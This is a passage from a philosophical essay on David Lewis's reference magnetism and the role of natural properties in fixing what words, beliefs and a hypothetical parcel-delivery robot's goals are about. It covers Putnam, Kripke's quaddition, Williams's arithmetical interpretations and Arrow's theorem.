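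Lewis accepted Merrill's suggestion but made eligibility a matter of degree. On his view, the correct interpretation best balances making our theory true with assigning natural referents. This explains how people could talk about cats and stars long before they had words for the properties of quarks. If "cat" referred to one of those properties, its referent would be more natural, but almost everything anyone has said about cats would be false. Philosophers call this view reference magnetism. It holds that, other things equal, words or thoughts are about the more natural of the candidates that fit.

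The right trade-off between truth and naturalness is vague, so some indeterminacy remains. Lewis thinks Quine's undetached rabbit parts are only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. Naturalness may therefore not settle what "gavagai" refers to.

### "Just more theory"

Putnam objected that any such constraint, once stated, is just more theory, which we can reinterpret like the rest. Suppose we add to our theory the sentence "The word 'fish' applies to a natural class". We can then reinterpret "natural class" so that it applies to the class of the spoon and the lemon, which makes the new sentence true along with the others.

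Lewis replies that an interpretation has to satisfy the constraint itself, not just make a statement of the constraint true. The class of the spoon and the lemon isn't natural, whatever we use the words "natural class" to mean. Similarly, a bridge that can carry only ten tonnes will collapse under twenty even if everyone starts calling twenty tonnes "ten tonnes".

The rejoinder rests on Putnam's assumption that "we interpret our languages or nothing does". If this were true, a constraint on reference would exist only if we had laid it down. Lewis agrees that we couldn't lay one down, because we would have to use words that didn't yet have determinate meanings. But he rejects the assumption. He holds that what a word refers to depends partly on what its speakers do and partly on how eligible the possible referents are, whether or not the speakers have decided that eligibility matters.

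An opponent can still ask how the words in Lewis's answer got their meanings, and can repeat the question after every reply. Lewis thinks this shows only that the opponent can't lose the debate, not that the answer is wrong. In a letter summarised by the University of Manchester (2017), he granted that he and Putnam had reached a draw, since neither could defeat the other without arguing in a circle. This seems fair, because Lewis shows that a constraint could work without our stipulating it, but his case that there is such a constraint takes it as obvious that our words have fairly determinate meanings. He therefore has little to offer someone who doubts this.

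### From words to desires

The parcel robot has no language, but Putnam's problem also arises for beliefs and desires, as the proof about swapping worlds shows. Lewis expected this, and thought Putnam had started in the wrong place because we should interpret people's beliefs and desires before their words. His solution is similar to the one for words. He takes the content of a desire to be a property that the agent wants to have, such as having a long life, and holds that more natural properties are more eligible to be desired.

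Lewis's example of a gerrymandered desire is the desire to live a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Suppose that Maria, who was born on a Tuesday, wears a seat belt and has given up smoking. Her behaviour fits this desire as well as it fits a plain desire for a long life. If she found a birth certificate that said she was born on a Monday, we might be able to tell the two apart, because with the gerrymandered desire she might start to count weeks. But we can also interpret her as believing that, for people born on a Monday, trying to live as long as possible is the surest way to reach an even number of weeks. Then she would keep wearing her seat belt whatever the certificate said. Lewis would say that she wants a long life, because that is the more natural content.

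Lewis holds that to have a desire is to be assigned it by the best interpretation, and that the naturalness of the contents is part of what makes an interpretation good. He therefore rejects reading the naturalness constraint as a psychological claim that people tend to be interested in natural properties. That reading assumes that we could first find out what people want and then check how natural it is, but he thinks that without the constraint there would be nothing definite to find out. Lewis also needs a property's naturalness to be independent of our thoughts, since he uses it to explain what our thoughts are about.

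### Adding and quadding

Lewis applied the same idea to a puzzle that Saul Kripke had found in Wittgenstein. Quaddition is an operation that gives the same answers as addition unless one of the numbers is above 1,000, when the answer is always 5. Suppose a pupil has never done a sum with numbers that large, and all her answers so far are correct for both operations. We would say that she means to add, but nothing she has said or written seems to rule out quadding. Even if she told herself to "carry on in the usual way", we could interpret that as an instruction to quadd.

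We may not be able to show that she intends to add by pointing out that she would answer 1,203 if someone asked her for 1,200 + 3, because she might not answer at all. Faced with large numbers, she might put down her pencil and complain that the sums were too hard. She would then neither add nor quadd, and we would still think that she had been intending to add.

A more naive reply is that adding means doing the same thing with large numbers as with small ones, whereas quadding means doing something different. Lewis thinks this reply is correct but needs natural properties to defend it. Addition isn't perfectly natural, but it is more natural than quaddition, whose definition needs an extra clause for large numbers. The pupil's states fit both interpretations, so the more eligible one is correct by default. Kripke's puzzle arises because we can find nothing about the pupil that favours addition,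 but on Lewis's view we don't need to, provided that nothing about her favours quaddition either.

A person can still intend to quadd. Lewis imagines someone who decides that it would be fun to tease philosophers and explicitly tells herself that she will quadd from now on. If we interpreted her as intending to add, we would have trouble making sense of her decision. The less natural content fits her decision better, and this can outweigh its being less natural.

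### When the robot would want parcels in the canal

Interpretation (b), on which the robot wants parcels at the loading bay before 2030 and in the canal afterwards, resembles the intention to quadd. Interpretation (a) is preferred by default, but certain facts about the robot could make (b) correct.

Suppose the engineer sets the robot's clock to 2031 and the robot drives to the canal. We can no longer accept (a) as it stands, because a robot that wanted its parcels at the bay and knew where the bay was would have gone there. We could save (a) by supposing that the robot believes the bay and the canal change places in 2030, but the content of that belief has to include the date too, so naturalness no longer clearly favours (a). Whether the robot has a strange desire or a strange belief now depends more on how it responds to evidence. If it sees a parcel sink, receives an up-to-date map and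 returns to the bay, it was probably mistaken about where the bay was. If it goes on dropping parcels into the water whatever we show it, we should accept (b), because (a) requires a belief that no evidence could change, whereas (b) requires only an odd desire.

(b) can be correct even if nobody runs these tests, because fit depends on what the robot would do. The engineer might also find a line in the robot's software that takes effect on 1 January 2030. If the line changes where the bay is on the robot's map, it will give the robot a false belief, which the robot may later correct. If it instead changes which of two correctly mapped places the robot delivers to, it is good evidence for (b).

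On Lewis's view, it also matters how many robots contain the line. If a saboteur added it to one robot out of 500, and it works like the crossed wire, it may count as a fault that stops the robot from getting its parcels to the bay, where it wants them. If the manufacturer put the line in all 500, they are not faulty copies of a normal robot, because every robot has the line.

The repaired versions of (b), by contrast, never fit any behaviour better than (a) does, so they can't overcome (a)'s advantage in naturalness. If Lewis is right, a robot that behaves in every circumstance as (a) implies does not have a secret desire about the canal.

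### Did Lewis apply naturalness to words?

Many philosophers have taken Lewis to hold that a predicate means the most natural property that roughly agrees with how people use it. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* attributes a view of this kind to him, on which naturalness helps to select a theory of meaning for a language. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, thinks this misreads Lewis. On his reading, Lewis explains language by conventions. For example, English speakers try to say "it's raining" only when it is raining, and expect others to do the same. These conventions concern whole sentences and consist largely of people's intentions and expectations. Naturalness affects the meanings of ordinary sentences only indirectly, by helping to determine what people intend and expect. It has a more direct role only for sentences that nobody uses, which are mostly too long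 and complicated. Their meanings come from the most natural extension of the rules for the sentences people do use.

Schwarz also objects to the view itself. Suppose he introduces the word "poiu" for anything that is the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. If words were attracted to natural properties, "poiu" might apply only to members of the administration, without any speaker knowing it. A magnetist could answer that an explicit definition is the kind of positive fact that can favour a less natural meaning, as with "grue". But the objection counts against a version on which naturalness outweighs what everyone in a community intends.

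In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson takes a position between Schwarz's and the usual one. Naturalness affects what it is reasonable to believe, which affects what beliefs a charitable interpreter should ascribe, and speakers' beliefs help to determine what their words mean. Someone who has seen only green emeralds has good reason to believe that all emeralds are green, but not that they are all grue. So we should ascribe the first belief to her, which is why her word "green" means green. Weatherson thinks that choosing the most natural meaning consistent with use is a helpful shortcut in ordinary cases, but he doesn't think it was Lewis's theory.

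In *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism* (2019), Janssen-Lauret and MacBride defend the magnetist reading. In passages that Schwarz quotes, they argue that Lewis's earlier work explained only the truth conditions of whole sentences, and that he needed magnetism to explain what individual words refer to. They also cite his letters, including one from 2001 where he wrote that fairly determinate content of thought or language requires reference magnetism. Schwarz replies that the letters are compatible with an indirect influence through thought. He adds that Lewis's reply to Putnam was supposed to make some sentences false, so it can't just be a way of choosing referents once the truth conditions of sentences are settled. But he admits that his reading has trouble explaining a footnote in "Many, but Almost One", where Lewis says that some things are by nature more eligible than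 others to be referents or objects of thought.

Schwarz and Weatherson seem right about the order of explanation. In both papers where Lewis answers Putnam, he says it would be better to start with thought, and Sider agrees that Lewis used the theory about words only as a simple illustration. The footnote suggests that Lewis was still happy to describe the result as a fact about reference.

### Whole systems of belief and desire

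The two sides agree that naturalness helps determine what an agent thinks and wants, which is the most important point for goals. But if we take words as our model, we will look for an inner symbol, such as the location stored in the robot's memory, and ask which natural thing it stands for. Lewis didn't assume that agents have inner symbols, and he applied his constraint to the functions C and V together, which represent all of an agent's credences and values.

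This matters for the case of the film. Within any one possible world, the robot values an ordinary state of affairs, such as parcels in the sea. The gerrymandering appears only when we compare worlds where the robot sees the film with worlds where it doesn't, so we would miss it if we considered each destination by itself. Considering the whole system also stops an interpreter from making a desire look simple by moving its strange conditions into a belief, as in the attempt to save (a) after the clock test.

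It is unclear how to measure the naturalness of a whole system. Schwarz points out that Lewis says very little about how the naturalness of properties constrains an agent's probabilities and utilities. Weatherson raises a related difficulty. If the contents of beliefs are properties, then to believe that all emeralds are green is to ascribe to oneself the property of being in a world where all emeralds are green. Everything in such a world has this property, so sharing it doesn't make things alike. The same is true of the property of being in a world where all emeralds are grue. Weatherson concludes that the kind of naturalness that matters here concerns how much evidence one needs for a belief, not how much things resemble one another. The proposal about definitions seems to survive this objection, since the grue property still has a longer definition than the green one.

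Schwarz doubts that Lewis needs a general principle about naturalness. We could instead list the particular things that people don't normally believe or want. For example, people don't normally believe that their soup turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. This may work for people, whose ordinary beliefs and desires we know well. But we have no such list for a parcel robot, so without a general principle it would be much harder to say which of its possible desires are strange.

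## Whether eligibility picks out the right interpretation

Even if some properties really are more natural than others, and a preference for natural contents is part of what makes an interpretation correct, that preference might favour an absurd interpretation over a sensible one or fail to rule out absurd interpretations. It might also rule out strange desires that some agents have, or conflict with the other constraints, with nothing to settle which should prevail.

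### Words that refer to numbers

Lewis's reply to Putnam works well when the perverse interpretation is a twisted version of the ordinary one. To say what "cat" means on such an interpretation, we take its ordinary meaning and add a clause about which things have changed places. If the ordinary definition takes n symbols, the only twisted definition anyone has described takes at least n + 1. But Williams (2007) points out in *Eligibility and Inscrutability* that this guarantees nothing about interpretations that don't start from the ordinary one.

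Williams builds an interpretation with a method that the logician Leon Henkin used to prove that every consistent theory is true on some interpretation. A simple example is a theory with two sentences, "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog".

1. Introduce a name for an example of each. The theory now also contains "Fido is a dog" and "Betsy is not a dog".
2. Keep adding sentences, without contradiction, until the theory contains every sentence of its language or that sentence's negation. For instance, it now contains "Fido is not Betsy".
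3. Let the theory be about the names themselves, so that "Fido" refers to the word "Fido". If the theory says that two names stand for the same thing, count them as one object.
4. Let each predicate apply to the objects that the theory says it applies to. "Dog" then applies to "Fido" and not to "Betsy".
5. Replace the names with numbers, such as 0 for "Fido" and 1 for "Betsy". "Dog" now applies to 0 and not to 1, and both of the original sentences are true.

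Williams applies this to the sum of our platitudes, meaning all the sentences we find too obvious to question. He assumes they are consistent with there being only finitely many things. (If ours are not, we can consider a more cautious community.) We can then interpret the platitudes as being about the numbers up to some limit, and define each predicate by listing the numbers it applies to. The complete list is enormous but has a finite length, m.

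The platitudes determine m, the length of the arithmetical interpretation, regardless of physics. But the length of the ordinary interpretation depends on physics, because it has to define cats and tables in terms of fundamental properties. Williams imagines worlds that are just like ours from the quarks up, but where quarks consist of smaller particles, which may themselves consist of smaller ones. Each extra layer makes the definition of "cat" longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that m is 1,000 million symbols, that the ordinary interpretation takes 200 million if quarks are fundamental, and that each extra layer triples this. With one extra layer the ordinary interpretation takes 600 million symbols, and with two it takes 1,800 million. Both interpretations make all the platitudes true, so in the last world the arithmetical one is better because it is shorter, and the word "cat" does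 not apply to cats.

Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean. It is hard to believe that people who live exactly as we do could be talking about something else because of what quarks are made of. Our own world might also be Pythagorean, since nobody has calculated either length. Even if it isn't, we have no grounds for confidence that it isn't, so it is unclear how we know what our words refer to.

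### Replies to the arithmetical interpretation

Williams reports that the philosopher John Hawthorne asked at a workshop whether the worlds with extra layers could contain quarks at all. If being a quark is a fundamental property here, and a property can't be fundamental in one world but not in another, then the particles in those worlds, which have smaller parts, aren't quarks. Williams answers that the particles need only play the same role as quarks, and the animals made of them the same role as cats. The property that plays the role of being a cat will still have a longer definition. This seems right, since the inhabitants would say and do the same things whatever we called their particles.

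Hawthorne also raised the possibility of a symmetrical universe, where everything has an exact twin far away. An interpretation on which our words refer to the twins would use equally natural properties. Williams thinks that Lewis can exclude most cases of this kind, because "I" would have to refer to the speaker's twin, which takes slightly longer to define than the speaker.

Drobňák (2021), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, objects that Williams has shown only that the arithmetical interpretation makes the platitudes true whatever the physics. Its naturalness may still depend on the physics. An interpretation has a degree of naturalness only if we can define it in fundamental terms, and if physics supplies all the fundamental terms, the arithmetical interpretation may have no such definition. If mathematics has fundamental terms of its own, we would be comparing the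 lengths of definitions in two different vocabularies. Drobňák likens this to judging a high jump by measuring one athlete in centimetres and the other in inches, and would allow comparisons only between candidates defined in the same terms.

Williams has to assume, as he does in a footnote, that mathematical vocabulary has some finite definition in fundamental terms, and that this definition is the same in every world. But Drobňák's rule has a drawback too. It lets us compare addition with quaddition, because both are defined mathematically, but if numbers and apples need different vocabularies, we can't use naturalness to decide whether a child is thinking about numbers or apples.

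Weatherson argues that the objection misreads Lewis's theory. The arithmetical interpretation is a problem for a theory on which meaning depends only on naturalness and a thin notion of use, such as which sentences people accept. Lewis explains what people mean partly by what they believe and do when they hear one another speak. In Weatherson's example, O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge" and Daniels walks to the fridge. This is sensible if Daniels wants a beer and has just learned where to find one, but not if he has just heard a claim about numbers. Weatherson rejects the suggestion that the walk is itself a mathematical reply in a sign language. He and his family, including an infant, once left Lower Manhattan because the mayor had announced an evacuation before a hurricane. He argues that nobody would go to that much trouble to make a remark about arithmetic, especially since the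 mayor couldn't see them leave.

Williams doesn't claim to have refuted Lewis's convention-based account of language, but he notes that one could apply the theory he attacks to sentences in a language of thought, if there is one. Suppose the parcel robot stores its goal as a sentence, and we interpret the sentence as a truth of arithmetic. Such truths hold in every possible world, so the robot gets what it wants whatever it does. This interpretation fits the robot's behaviour, since each action is at least as good as the others, but only in the way that a constant utility function does. It gives us no reason to expect the robot to go round the pallet. So Weatherson's point also applies to goals, provided we require an interpretation to explain behaviour and not merely be consistent with it.

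### Which constraint excludes which interpretation

Constant utility also shows that an interpretation can be perverse without involving unnatural contents. The table lists the main perverse interpretations of the parcel robot and the constraint that best excludes each one.

| Interpretation | What excludes it |
|---|---|
| (b) It wants parcels at the bay before 2030 and in the canal afterwards | Natural contents |
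| It wants parcels to reach customers if it sees the film of the trucks, and to end up in the sea otherwise | Natural contents, applied to the whole system |
| (d) It wants parcels in the canal and mistakes the bay for the canal | Reasonable learning |
| It grows surer every morning that the bay will have moved by the next day | Reasonable learning |
| It believes that there is nothing beyond the warehouse grounds | What is plausible before any evidence |
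| (c) It wants to make exactly the movements it makes | Limits on basic desires |
| It is indifferent to everything | Limits on basic desires |
| It wants a saucer of mud for its own sake | Limits on basic desires |
| It wants the warehouse to burn down once it has been scrapped | Simplicity of the whole system |
| Robot number 12 wants parcels at the bay whenever it stops to recharge | Natural physical states |

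The belief in a void is like the belief in the bubble puzzle, and the properties it involves are natural enough. Being empty is about as simple as a condition can be, and it takes far fewer symbols to define than a town full of customers. If we chose between the two beliefs by the length of their definitions, we would choose the void. To exclude it, we have to say that a robot that watches trucks leave and return should expect them to have somewhere to go.

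One could reply that this expectation rests on naturalness too, because it treats the unobserved parts of the world as resembling the observed parts, but Weatherson gives a reason for doubt. Colours are easy to generalise about, although they are far from fundamental. Being an electron is much closer to fundamental, but someone who didn't know this would have no special reason to generalise from one electron to the next. So a property's naturalness doesn't by itself settle how readily we should generalise from its observed instances, and the limits on what is plausible need a separate account.

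The desire about the burning warehouse is different. Its content is ordinary, but it is an idle addition to the robot's other desires, because no evidence the robot could receive while working bears on whether it has the desire. Williams describes a similar problem about laws of nature. We could add to physics a law about what atoms do when they travel faster than light, and if no atom ever does, the new theory agrees with every observation. Lewis held that the laws belong to the theory that best balances simplicity, informativeness and agreement with the facts. He could therefore leave out the idle law, which makes the theory longer without improving it. On Williams's reading, the preference for natural referents is an application of the same idea.

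The idle desire about the warehouse is ruled out for the same reason. But a preference for short descriptions also favours interpreting the robot as indifferent to everything. Having no preferences takes the least to describe, and it is consistent with any behaviour. Only a view about what agents care about can exclude that interpretation.

The gaps are a serious problem for anyone who relies on naturalness alone. Lewis didn't rely on it alone; he wrote in 1983 that the principles of charity would "impute other things as well" as eligible contents. But he said very little about these other things, even though six of the ten interpretations in the table depend on limits other than natural contents and reasonable learning. Common sense can supply many of these limits when we interpret people, but it helps less with a parcel robot.

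### Unnatural desires that agents really have

A preference for natural contents can also exclude too much. A program might prepare tax returns in a country where most people pay a fifth of their income, students pay nothing, farmers pay a special rate, and everybody's rate changes in 2030. If the program applies all of these rules correctly, we would say its goal is for the returns to comply with the tax code. This content has exceptions, a date and no obvious unity, much like the desire about the bay and the canal.

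Suppose the program has prepared 1,000 returns, 40 of them under special rules. An interpreter considers the simpler hypothesis that it wants everybody to pay a fifth of their income. This hypothesis accounts for the other 960 returns, and its definition is 50,000 symbols shorter than the definition of complying with the tax code. If the interpreter counts each unexplained return as equivalent to 1,000 symbols, the simpler hypothesis incurs a penalty of 40,000 symbols but saves 50,000. The interpreter therefore concludes that the program wants everybody to pay a fifth and has made 40 mistakes.

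If fit comes first, as Elliott reads Lewis, a good reply is that the simpler hypothesis doesn't fit, because it implies that the program would charge a student nothing. We could make it fit by supposing that the program believes students have no income. But we would need another strange belief for the farmers and another for the change in 2030, and the resulting interpretation would be about as complicated as the tax code.

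But we can't give fit absolute priority. Suppose that every copy of the program adds up wrongly when a form has exactly 13 entries. The interpretation that fits best is then that the program wants returns to comply with the code unless they have 13 entries. If any gain in fit outweighed any loss of naturalness, we could never say that the program had made a mistake. We also can't call this a fault in one unusual copy, as we might with the robot that has a crossed wire. The interpreter has to let naturalness outweigh a small failure of fit, but not the rules for students and farmers.

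The length of a content's definition is a poor guide to how much weight the content deserves. It would probably rank compliance with a tax code below grue, since taxes, income and legislatures are much further from physics than colours and dates are. But a property can be far from physics without combining unlike cases. Drobňák notes that being a molecule of water is more natural than being wooden, because its definition is shorter, yet this doesn't make carpenters more likely to want water. Lewis can reply that wood and water don't compete, since only one of them fits what carpenters do. When candidates do compete and neither fits perfectly, we need a measure that separates complicated goals from gerrymandered ones.

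### Interpretation as an election

Anandi Hattiangadi doubts that there is any satisfactory way to weigh the constraints. Hattiangadi argues that each constraint alone leaves the intended interpretation tied with bizarre ones, so the interpreter has to combine them. In the version Elliott discusses, the three constraints act as voters, each ranking all the candidate interpretations. Rationalisation ranks them by how well they make sense of the agent's behaviour, Charity by how reasonable the agent's beliefs are given its evidence, and Naturalness by how natural their contents are.

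Suppose that a robot takes most of its parcels to the bay, but usually takes them to the canal when its clock shows a date after 2030. Consider three interpretations:

- X: it wants parcels at the bay and believes, in spite of a good map, that the bay and the canal change places in 2030.
- Y: it wants parcels at the bay before 2030, and afterwards in the canal except on Mondays. Its beliefs are all reasonable.
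- Z: it wants parcels at the bay and reads its map carelessly.

Say that X makes sense of 98 out of 100 test runs, Y of 95 and Z of 90. The rankings might then be as follows, where 1 is best:

| | Rationalisation | Charity | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If one interpretation beats another by ranking higher on at least two of the three principles, then X beats Y on Rationalisation and Naturalness, Y beats Z on Rationalisation and Charity, and Z beats X on Charity and Naturalness. Every interpretation loses to another one, which is an instance of Condorcet's paradox.

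A different voting rule doesn't solve the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow listed some conditions that a fair way of combining rankings should meet:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It produces a consistent ranking, so that if X is above Y and Y is above Z, X is above Z.
- If all the voters put X above Y, so does the result.
- No voter is a dictator, meaning one whose strict preferences the result always follows.
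- How the result ranks X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, no procedure meets all of these conditions except in the simplest cases, such as a choice between two options. For instance, we could give an interpretation one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. X, Y and Z then tie with three points each, which is consistent. But if we remove Z and count again, X beats Y by two points to one. Whether X is a better interpretation than Y would depend on whether we had also considered Z, which violates the last condition.

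Elliott replies that this is the wrong way to divide up Lewis's theory, because behaviour and evidence don't impose separate constraints. If nobody has ever lit the warning lamp in the warehouse, what the robot would do on seeing it lit affects neither Rationalisation's ranking nor Charity's. So no compromise between the two rankings can take this disposition into account, whereas Lewis's definition of fit does. Elliott would accept a comparison with voting if the voters were fit and humanity, and fit took priority.

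This is right about Lewis, but regrouping the constraints doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem, which applies to two voters as well as to three. Putting fit first does avoid it, by making fit a dictator in Arrow's sense. A dictator would be objectionable in an election, where each voter deserves a say, but a theory of belief and desire doesn't have to treat its constraints fairly. However, the tax program's mistakes gave us a reason not to let fit always override the other constraints. And when several interpretations fit equally well, the limits on desires, learning and contents may still give conflicting rankings.

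Another way out is to use more information than rankings contain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, many theorists now study what becomes possible when we relax Arrow's restrictive assumptions. If we know how much better one interpretation is than another in each respect, we can weight the differences and add them up. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* proposes adding up the degrees of naturalness of all the contents that an interpretation assigns to words, which makes sense only if these degrees are numbers and not just places in a ranking. To add naturalness to fit, we would also need an exchange rate, such as the 1,000 symbols for each unexplained tax return. Hedden and Nebel count belief and desire, on Lewis's account, among the concepts that combine several dimensions, and they argue that a related impossibility result relies on too restrictive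 a view of measurement. Even if they are right that such combinations are possible, someone still has to specify the exchange rate, which Lewis never did.

Some verdicts don't depend on the exchange rate. The repaired version of (b), on which the robot is certain that 2030 has not yet come whatever its clock shows, fits no better than (a), has less natural contents and includes a less reasonable belief. Any weights would favour (a), and so would Arrow's condition about unanimous voters. The exchange rate does matter for X, Y and Z, and Lewis could accept that there is no fact about which of them is correct. It may also matter for whether the robot believes that there is nothing beyond the warehouse grounds, if the simplicity of a void counts in favour of ascribing that belief. Lewis could hardly accept that this is indeterminate, so he would have to give plausibility much more weight than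 simplicity.

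## Whether naturalness is a fact about the world or about interpreters

Even if Lewis could say exactly how naturalness trades off against fit and plausibility, his theory would still require some properties to be more natural than others regardless of what anyone thinks. If none are, preferring natural contents is only preferring the contents we find natural. Interpreters who find different contents natural could then ascribe different goals to the same machine without being mistaken.

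### From objective goals to natural properties

We can set this out as an argument with three premises:

- *Ranking*: A system has one goal rather than another only if some contents rank above others that fit its behaviour equally well.
- *Independence*: The ranking is objective only if it does not derive from the interests of interpreters.
- *Monopoly*: Only natural properties supply a ranking that does not derive from those interests.

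It follows that if there is an objective fact about which goal a system has, some properties are objectively more natural than others. The argument doesn't prove that there are natural properties, because someone who is sure that there are none can accept all three premises and conclude that there are no objective facts about goals.

Lewis's proof about swapping worlds supports Ranking, because it shows that fit alone doesn't exclude absurd interpretations. Davidson could accept Ranking too, since he was content to leave some choices between interpretations open. Independence and Monopoly are more contentious, and a disagreement about the parcel robot helps to test them.

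Ruth sorts things much as we do. Stan grew up with the word "stowed", which applies to parcels at the loading bay before 2030 and to parcels in the canal from then on, and his other words work in a similar way. Both of them know everything the robot would do in any circumstances. Ruth says that it wants parcels at the bay, while Stan says that it wants parcels stowed, and that it expects the place at the end of the corridor to be the bay until 2030 and the canal afterwards, and to look the same throughout. In Stan's vocabulary, this is just expecting the place to stay as it is. Both interpretations fit everything the robot would do, so no experiment on its behaviour can show that Stan is wrong, and if he is wrong, something other than its behaviour must make him so.

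### Natural properties and natural kinds

Natural properties are different from natural kinds, such as gold or tigers. The members of a natural kind have many features in common, so we can learn a lot about the rest by studying a few. A chemist who has measured the melting point of one pure sample of gold knows the melting point of the others. Negative charge may be a perfectly natural property, but negatively charged things hardly form a kind, because an electron and a rubbed balloon have little else in common. Tigers are a standard example of a kind, although being a tiger is far from being a fundamental physical property.

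Biological species fit poorly with the older philosophical view that all members of a kind share an essence. Slater reports that philosophers of biology therefore welcomed Richard Boyd's account, on which a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Common ancestry, for example, is why tigers tend to have stripes, sharp claws and a taste for meat, though a particular tiger may lack one of these.

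One can believe in natural kinds without believing that every property has a degree of naturalness. But a list of natural kinds would not settle the dispute between Ruth and Stan, because neither the parcels at the bay nor the stowed parcels form a natural kind. The argument works only if everything a machine might want can be ranked by naturalness, including goals about loading bays and tax returns.

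### The realist case

Realists about naturalness accept all three premises and say that Stan is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when they call naturalness objective, they mean that if one property is more natural than another, it would still have been more natural if our interests had been very different or intelligent life had never existed.

One way to explain naturalness is with Armstrong's universals, since there are only enough of them to account for how things resemble one another and what they can cause. There is no universal of being owned by Fred, or of being golden or wooden. Another option is to treat naturalness as basic. A third is to start with resemblance and define a natural property as one whose instances resemble each other in a way that nothing else resembles them. Lewis points out that this requires a relation that can hold among any number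 of things while contrasting them with any number of others, which is more than the familiar resemblance between two things.

The main reason to believe any of these theories is that naturalness is useful elsewhere. Sider lists laws of nature and the structure of space and time among the topics it bears on. For Lewis, laws belong to the system of truths that best balances simplicity and informativeness. Eddon and Meacham, in *No Work for a Theory of Universals*, use an example of Lewis's to explain why the choice of vocabulary matters. Let F be a predicate that applies to everything in the actual world and to nothing in any other possible world. The theory "Everything is F" is short, but it implies every truth about our world, because ours is the only world where it is true. It would therefore be the best system, and every truth would be a law, including trivial ones such as what you had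 for breakfast. Lewis avoids this by requiring the predicates of the best system to stand for perfectly natural properties.

Lewis similarly uses naturalness to avoid counting too many causes. When someone hits a glass and it breaks, we might say that both the stresses frozen into the glass and its fragility caused it to break. Lewis suggests that only the stresses did, because fragility is too unnatural a property to cause anything. Brown and Wildman note that many philosophers have adopted the distinction between natural and unnatural properties because it has so many uses, although sceptics consider it "spooky" metaphysics.

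If we need natural properties for laws and causes anyway, we may as well use them to interpret agents. This argument supports the perfectly natural properties better than the ranking that an interpreter needs. The laws of physics concern properties like mass and charge, whereas Ruth and Stan disagree about a bay and a canal. Lewis connects the two by ranking properties according to how long their definitions are in perfectly natural terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Sider's worry that properties like green and grue may have only infinitely long definitions of this kind, which would make them equally natural. Stan might then not be wrong, even if physics has all the natural properties it needs.

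Weatherson also asks what we should do if we doubt that one characteristic of properties can play all the roles Lewis gave to naturalness. Drobňák (2018) gives some reason for this doubt in *Epistemological Naturalness*. He argues that nothing guarantees agreement between two measures of naturalness, the length of a definition and the amount of evidence one needs to form a belief. If they disagree, the usefulness of naturalness in physics is a weak reason to rely on it when we interpret a robot.

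Realists may also have to believe in more than natural properties. In *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, Sud argues that a ranking of properties doesn't settle what our word "everything" covers. On a slightly stronger assumption, he shows that the ranking leaves even our predicates radically indeterminate, unless the possible meanings of logical words also differ in naturalness. Sider accepts that they do. A similar problem arises over whether the robot wants every parcel to be at the bay or only every parcel within some large region. Both desires involve the same properties, being a parcel and being at the bay, and differ only in what "every" covers. To distinguish them, a realist may have to say that some kinds of generality are more natural than others, and physicists don't discover facts of that kind.

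### Why Lewis would not define naturalness by what we think about

Lewis rejects the simpler view that the natural properties are just those that people think about. He calls it a "psychologistic theory of naturalness" and argues that it is circular. We need the ranking to settle whether Ruth thinks about bays or about places that are bays before 2030 and canals afterwards, so we can't use what she thinks about to define the ranking.

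*Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes Lewis's earlier view, from 1975, that the meanings of the parts of sentences were no more objective than our ways of evaluating grammars. This is tolerable for grammar, because we can apply our standards to grammars if our thoughts already have determinate contents. But appealing to those standards doesn't help explain how our thoughts get their contents.

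The same difficulty affects most substitutes for naturalness, since they start from people's languages, interests or standards.

### Entrenchment and relativity

Goodman's own solution to the problem of grue was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have made many more predictions with "green", and with words that apply to the same things, than with "grue". Mormann (1993) connects this criterion with the question of whether the geometry of space is a matter of convention.

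If we rank goals by entrenchment, Ruth is right according to her community's history, and Stan is right according to his. Any historian could check which words each community has used, but that wouldn't settle which community's words to prefer. Someone who ranks goals this way can accept Independence, but then has to give up the claim that goals are objective. Lewis's circle is also a problem. Every prediction about emeralds that our ancestors made and tested with the word "green" came true whether they meant green or grue, so we can't tell from a word's history which property people meant by it.

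Barry Taylor proposed an openly relative substitute for naturalness in 1993. As Eddon and Meacham explain, philosophers who take this approach to laws hold that something can be a law relative to one language and not to another, but never simply a law. Similarly, we could say that relative to Ruth's language the robot wants parcels at the bay, and relative to Stan's it wants them stowed. Then neither Ruth nor Stan is mistaken, and there is no further question about what the robot really wants.

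Eddon and Meacham object that relativity about laws would spread to causes, explanations, reference and states of mind, and that this would lead to conflicting advice. Suppose a company has dumped toxins near a town's water supply and has to pay compensation only if the toxins caused the town's high rate of cancer. If they caused it relative to one language but not relative to another, we can't say whether the company owes anything. Relative goals cause similar trouble. A warehouse might have a rule that staff must switch off any robot that wants parcels in the canal after 2030. Staff should then switch this robot off if they use Stan's language but leave it running if they use Ruth's. We could make the rule relative to a language too, but someone would still have to choose the language.

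We could instead treat "wants" like "here", so that its meaning depends on who is speaking. Eddon and Meacham consider a similar view about laws, on which Aristotle and Newton would each speak truly about the laws by their own standards. They would only be talking past each other, like one person who says "I am at the North Pole" and another who says "I am in Massachusetts". Ruth and Stan would also be talking past each other, although they certainly seem to disagree.

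A more promising idea is to apply our actual standards to every case, including imaginary cases in which people have other standards. By our standards, Ruth is right and Stan is wrong, and he would still have been wrong if we had all grown up with his vocabulary. This ranking therefore passes the Stanford Encyclopedia's test of objectivity, since it would have been the same whatever our interests had been. But it still derives from our interests, and Stan could apply his own standards in the same way. Lewis once relied on this move to defend his theory of laws, and later called it a "cosmetic remedy". One could reject Independence and say that passing the test is all the objectivity we need, but then Ruth's standards are better than Stan's only because they are ours.

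### Naturalness as a convention

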